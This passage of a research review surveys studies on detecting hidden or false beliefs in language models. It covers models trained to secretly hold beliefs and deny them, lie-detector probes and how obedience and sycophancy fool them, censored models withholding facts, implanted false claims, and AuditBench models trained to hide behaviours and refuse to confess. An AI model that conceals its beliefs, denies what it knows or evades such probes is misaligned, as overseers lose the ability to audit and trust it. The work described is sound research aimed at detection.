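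The researchers therefore trained 13 models of their own. Some secretly treated every user as a woman. In the reasoning before its reply, one such model wrote that it knew the user was female and should deny knowing, and the reply then denied it. To check that the models were not just reciting trained lines, the researchers set tasks that depended on the belief without mentioning it. One task was to translate "I was very pleased" into French, where the adjective's ending depends on the speaker's gender. The models trained to hold a belief about gender acted on it in 60% or 78% of such tasks, depending on which original model the researchers had used.

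Three detectors that use activations or answer probabilities had done well on models prompted to lie. Their median balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on lies and on honest answers, was 0.81 to 0.85, where guessing gives 0.5. On the trained models it fell to between 0.50 and 0.65. A fourth detector, a language model that read the models' reasoning as well as their replies, scored 0.82. But Cooney and colleagues had used the same reasoning text to confirm that the models held the beliefs, so they attribute part of that success to how they built the test.

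They point out that this circularity is hard to avoid. To show that a model holds a belief it denies, researchers must detect the lie in some setting, so their tests can't include opinions that every existing method misses.

### Truth probes during role-play

Role-play is an easier case because researchers know both what is true and what the character believes. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) used 15 historical characters, including Darwin. For each, they wrote 120 false statements the character would have accepted, such as that a "luminiferous aether" carries light, and 120 on similar topics the character would have rejected. They trained truth probes on 1,600 ordinary statements and scaled the readings so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones 1. If playing Darwin changed what Llama 3.3 70B represents as true, the readings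 for Darwin's errors should move toward 1.

A system prompt was enough to make the model identify itself as the character every time. The character's errors scored slightly higher than the other false statements, but they did not move into the range of true ones. Sturgeon and colleagues then compared three kinds of training:

- **Imitation:** 300 questions answered in character.
- **Open Character Training:** the model learns to prefer replies that fit a written description of the character's outlook, and then trains on the character's descriptions of itself.
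- **Emergent misalignment:** training on a narrow kind of harmful text, such as bad medical advice, makes the model malicious more generally. This version played no historical character, and its false statements included denials of historical atrocities.

| Training | Shift toward "true" on the probe | Defended the claim when challenged | Reasoned from the claim in a later task |
|---|---|---|---|
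| Imitation | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

After imitation training, the model often took back Darwin's error when challenged with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree," while still speaking as Darwin. It defended true statements from the character's era 65% of the time, so it was not simply backing down whenever it was challenged.

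The last two rows are less comparable than they look. The 0.28 covers only the two kinds of statement that moved most, while the 56% and 82% cover 13 kinds, including neutral ones. The 0.12 comes from layer 30, and Sturgeon and colleagues found that their standard probe could not distinguish true from false in chat-formatted text at around that depth. At layer 56, where the probe worked, the figure for Open Character Training was 0.20. The gap between deep character training and emergent misalignment may therefore be smaller than it appears in the table, but both clearly differ from imitation.

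The probes may also partly track how coherent or likely a statement is, not just whether it is true, as Sturgeon and colleagues accept. The characters' errors scored 0.43 on average after imitation training, but they had scored nearly as high before it. These errors sound plausible, since educated people once believed them.

These results seem to conflict with the earlier experiment, in which a liberal or conservative persona changed the readings of truth probes on controversial claims. The choice of claims may explain the difference. Almost all modern texts reject the aether, so a model has little reason to represent it as true, whoever is speaking. On the controversial claims, however, texts by liberals and conservatives disagree.

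Long conversations can have stronger effects than a single prompt. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) replayed to Gemma 3 27B a conversation in which a chatbot gradually came to describe itself as conscious. They had built their probe to work even when a prompt told the model to give the opposite of every real answer. The probe's readings for basic science questions stayed roughly the same throughout, but its readings for questions such as "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences) reversed, so that the answer the model first represented as false ended up represented as true. When the replayed script was an argument between two models about whether they were conscious, the readings swung back and forth depending on which model was speaking.

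Lampinen and colleagues treated denying consciousness as the factual answer, although whether a model is conscious is itself contested. The reversal doesn't depend on that choice, and a second conversation, in which the chatbot claimed to be a god, also produced a reversal. A probe reading on a contested question may therefore reflect the position reached in that conversation. Finding the model's usual position would at least require readings from fresh conversations as well.

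### Treating the Assistant's answer as the belief

If a model's characters have different beliefs, the designers of a lie detector must decide whose beliefs count. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) define a model's "default belief" as a stance that the helpful assistant consistently expresses when it has no incentive to lie. To measure it, they asked each question five times under a plain assistant prompt and discarded questions on which the answers disagreed with the facts. Under this definition, a model playing a flat-earther lies when it says the Earth is flat, even though the character believes it. They chose the definition for safety reasons, since a user receives the same falsehood whether or not the character believes it.

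The researchers collected 8,916 responses from three models, half from the Assistant and half from 15 characters who reject basic facts, such as an astrologer and a medieval physician. They tested eight earlier probes, one of them in two versions. In the first test, each answer followed the prompt that had produced it, so a probe could succeed just by distinguishing the Assistant's prompt from the character's. In the second, the true and false answers both followed the character's prompt.

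A third test separated whether an answer was true from whether it followed instructions. One example prompt is a request for 7 + 6 with the answer in square brackets. The options are "(13)", which is correct but breaks the rule, and "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. The table gives the AUC for Llama 3.3 70B. Figures below 0.5 mean the probe tended to rank false answers above true ones.

| What the probe was trained on | Separate prompts | Same character prompt | Truth against obedience |
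|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Answers to the follow-up "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| The new probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

Most of the earlier probes gave higher scores to obedient answers than to true ones. This matters for contested questions because sycophancy is a kind of obedience. If a model tells a conservative what they seem to want to hear, such a probe could mark the answer as sincere only because it is obedient.

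Von Klinski and colleagues trained the new probe partly on questions that came with an instruction to give the wrong answer, so that the true answer was the disobedient one. They note that its perfect score in the last column is therefore unsurprising. The 0.976 is better evidence, because these characters were not in the probe's training data. Other confusions probably remain. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe did almost perfectly on the obedience test and two similar ones, but scored only 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt.

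The definition of default belief assumes that the default persona says what the model takes to be true. It works for the shape of the Earth because researchers can compare the Assistant's answer with the facts, but nobody can check the assumption on a contested question. Developers reward neutral answers on politics, so the Assistant has an incentive to give them, and its consistent answer may just be the one that training favoured. A probe validated against these answers could at best predict what the Assistant would say. That could be useful when a model is playing another character, but it would not reveal an opinion that the Assistant itself withholds.

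### Withheld or absent

Developers can also train the Assistant itself to give false answers. Some Chinese companies train their open-weight models to censor politically sensitive subjects. Unlike the models that Cooney and colleagues trained, these models were not built for an experiment. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) used them to test ways of recovering what a model knows. They wrote 90 questions on 12 subjects and listed more than 1,500 facts that complete answers would include.

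The two main models often refused to answer or said something false, but sometimes they answered correctly. A model without the knowledge could hardly guess the right details, so the correct answers show that the models had been withholding them. The researchers then trained the models to be honest about unrelated subjects. Over ten attempts per question, this raised the share of facts one model revealed from 26% to 73%. None of the training text covered the censored subjects, so the facts must already have been in the model.

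Lie detection worked fairly well. When the researchers presented a censored model's own answer as another model's and asked whether it was accurate, the censored model judged it nearly as well as an uncensored model did. Linear probes trained on unrelated statements were about as accurate as this method for one of the two models and less accurate for the other. Asking for a confession was less reliable, and one model confessed more often after true answers than after false ones. No technique removed every false answer.

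It is harder to tell whether a model is withholding an opinion or has none than to tell whether it is withholding a fact or doesn't know it. Suppose a model stays neutral on a wealth tax in 18 of 20 conversations and supports it in the other two. It might still have no opinion, because a model without one will sometimes take a side by chance, and there are only two sides to take. If it had instead named the right person or place twice, we could infer that it knew the fact, because it would be unlikely to guess the right answer twice among so many possible ones.

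The methods that revealed facts could also create opinions. Some of them seem to have worked by weakening the model's habit of censorship, since even training on ordinary chat data made one model more truthful. Similar training might weaken a habit of political neutrality, but the opinions the model then gave could come from the new training or from whichever character had replaced the cautious one. Researchers can check factual answers against the record, but for opinions they would need to see the same stance emerge after several unrelated kinds of training.

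### How deeply a model holds an implanted fact

Planting a belief in a model avoids having to guess what it thinks. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. One was that cakes bake best at 450°F instead of 350°F. They compared three methods: a persuasive system prompt, a direct edit to the weights that store a fact, and further training on 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks, that treated the claim as true. They then measured in three ways how deeply the model held the belief.

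The first grade is for generality, or whether the model uses the claim in tasks that don't mention it. The tasks were to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. The prompt and the documents both passed this test for most claims, but the direct edit mostly failed.

The second grade is robustness, which is whether the model keeps the claim when challenged. The researchers told the model that someone had just trained it on something false and asked for its real opinion, or had another model argue against the claim for four turns. The prompted model often abandoned the claim. The model trained on documents usually defended it, except when the claim was absurd. One model used a false law of gravity to solve physics problems but rejected the same law when asked to find errors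 in a text.

The third grade is internal representation. Ordinary truth probes marked most of the implanted claims as true, whether they came from the prompt or the documents. In a stricter test, the researchers trained probes to separate implanted falsehoods from true statements. These probes detected most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones implanted by documents. The model may still believe a claim that the probes detected, because they could be responding to some other trace of the training. For instance, the invented documents contained more expressions of surprise than ordinary web pages.

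The prompts in this study changed the truth probes' outputs much more than prompts that told a model to be Darwin. For each claim, Slocum and colleagues wrote 20 prompts to persuade the model and kept the most effective one, whereas a prompt that assigns a character gives no reason to think the character is right.

### Grading an opinion in the same way

Suppose researchers train a model to support a wealth tax and want to know how deeply it holds the view.

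Researchers could test whether the trained view generalises by asking the model for plans to close a budget deficit, as suggested earlier for testing conduct. The model should favour the tax it was trained to support more often than it did before training. Its estimate of the tax's revenue should stay the same, because a person can support a tax without expecting it to raise more money. If the estimate rises, the training has planted a factual belief, and the support may follow from that belief. This could easily happen when the training uses invented documents, since most articles in favour of a tax also make claims about its effects.

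Robustness needs a different standard for contested questions than for implanted facts. Slocum and colleagues counted an implanted belief as deep when the model kept it against every argument. On a contested question, a model that never changed its view would seem more like it was repeating a slogan than like a thoughtful supporter. The model should keep its stance when a user merely says that many experts disagree, but become less confident when the user presents good evidence that wealthy people would move abroad.

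Internal representation is the hardest grade to transfer from facts to opinions. An implanted fact should resemble the facts that the model already knows, but no one has a set of opinions that the model is known to hold to compare an implanted opinion with. Researchers could instead use stances that the model expresses under every framing, such as opposition to torture. But those stances are mostly uncontested, and the resemblance might only show that the model represents both as things the Assistant says.

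Suppose that after training, the share of the model's budget plans that include a wealth tax rises from 30% to 70%, the model keeps its stance in 80% of plain challenges, and a truth probe's reading for "the government should introduce a wealth tax" barely changes. By the rules for factual beliefs, this belief fails the third test because the probe reading barely changed. But a truth probe may be the wrong way to measure a belief about what a government should do.

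### A stance may not be stored as a truth value

Truth probes learn from factual statements, but two people can agree on every fact about abortion or immigration and still disagree about policy because they care about different things. If a model's stance on immigration is to give migrants' interests more weight than those of low-paid citizens, the model may not represent any single sentence about immigration as true. A probe will still score such a sentence, but the score could reflect only how plausible the sentence sounds. Slocum and colleagues limit their conclusions to isolated facts and say that normative beliefs may need further work.

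Training a probe on moral statements doesn't solve the problem. Lampinen and colleagues built an "ethics" direction from yes-or-no moral questions, and it reversed after a user declared that it was opposite day. They suspect that the direction represented which answer the model was supposed to give. On contested questions, researchers need to separate that answer from the model's view.

Even on factual questions, when a probe's result differs from a model's answer, the model has seldom been lying. *Cognitive Dissonance* (2023) found only a few cases of deception and attributed most mismatches to the model computing its answer and the probed representation in different ways.

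### Planting an opinion and trying to recover it

A direct test would be to train a model to hold a known opinion, train it further to hide or vary that opinion, and score every method on recovering it. For a wealth tax, the researchers would need at least five versions of the model:

| Version | When asked for its opinion | In related tasks | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Supports the tax | Favours it | Supports |
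| Hidden | Stays neutral | Favours it | Supports |
| Adapted | Agrees with the asker | Favours it | Supports |
| Recited | Supports the tax | No preference | No view |
| Neutral | Stays neutral | No preference | No view |

Another set of models would oppose the tax, so a method that always leaned to one side could not do well. Asking the model directly, without saying who is asking, would give the right verdict only for the open and neutral versions. A probe or a battery of consistency tests would have to do better than that to be worth using, and it should not report an opinion for the last two versions.

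Researchers would use the related tasks to confirm the model's opinion and so establish the correct verdict. They would therefore need a different set of tasks to score a method based on conduct. They would also have to confirm the opinion again after training the model to conceal it, because the training might have erased it instead.

Nobody appears to have published this experiment in full, but several studies have done parts of it. In the study of opinions across languages, researchers trained models toward the left or the right, but did not train them to hide the change. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) planted preferences that they could measure exactly. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on choices made for 100 characters, such as Macbeth buying a flat. The choices followed random weights for features like size and ceiling height, and the models never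 saw these weights. When asked for them, the models gave figures that correlated at about 0.5 with the weights behind their own choices, and further training in self-description raised this to about 0.75. The original models' guesses were almost unrelated to those weights, so common sense does not explain the result.

A model can act on a preference without being able to report it accurately. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) repeated the experiment with Qwen3 32B. The model's choices soon correlated at 0.82 with the planted preferences, but its reports correlated at only 0.25 with its choices. Later in training, the correlation between its reports and choices reached 0.83, although it had received no training in reporting. The paper also measured how much models relied on the same components for choosing and reporting. In 32 pairs of models, the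 similarity averaged 0.34 for those that reported accurately and 0.08 for those that didn't. A test like this could help identify the recited version in the table, whose answers should depend on different components from its conduct. But the preferences were about washing machines and flats, they belonged to fictional characters, and no model was trying to hide them.

Two studies used only prompts to make models hide a political position. *Don't Change My View* (2025) told models to let a conspiracy theory influence their answers without mentioning it, and reliably detected the resulting shift in answers to general political questions. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) told GPT-3.5-turbo to answer the Political Compass as a Democrat or a Republican and to conceal this. The model's reasoning never mentioned the party, but its agreement with the propositions rose by 14.5 percentage points as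 a Democrat and 23.4 as a Republican. Because agreement rose in both cases, these figures show that the instruction had an effect but not which party the model had been assigned. In both studies, the position was also stated in the prompt, and the model may never have held it.

The closest attempt is *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), which trained each of 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, then trained them not to confess. Two of the behaviours are political, namely scepticism about regulating AI and a subtle preference for Russia's interests. An AI agent investigated each model and made ten guesses about what it was hiding. When the agent could only talk to the model in ordinary conversation, one of the guesses was right in 35.5% of runs. This rose to 58.0% with the best tool, which had another model write many varied openings for the target to continue as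 plain text. Tools that read or changed activations did less well overall.

On one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs by conversation alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder, and 14 with a second network that describes activations in words. With two tools that only sampled text, it succeeded in 15. These figures are probably optimistic, because this model was one of the 12 that Sheshadri and colleagues had used to develop their tools. The benchmark gives credit for naming the hidden behaviour, but does not test whether a method can measure how strong the stance is, or whether the stance stays the same across wordings, askers and languages.

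Planted opinions may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training changes a small and readable part of a model's activations, whereas an opinion acquired from billions of documents is probably more spread out. A method that can't recover a planted opinion would therefore be hard to defend, and even a successful method would need a harder test. Researchers could make the planted opinion more natural by mixing opinionated texts into a small model's initial training data, so that the model learns the opinion along with everything else.
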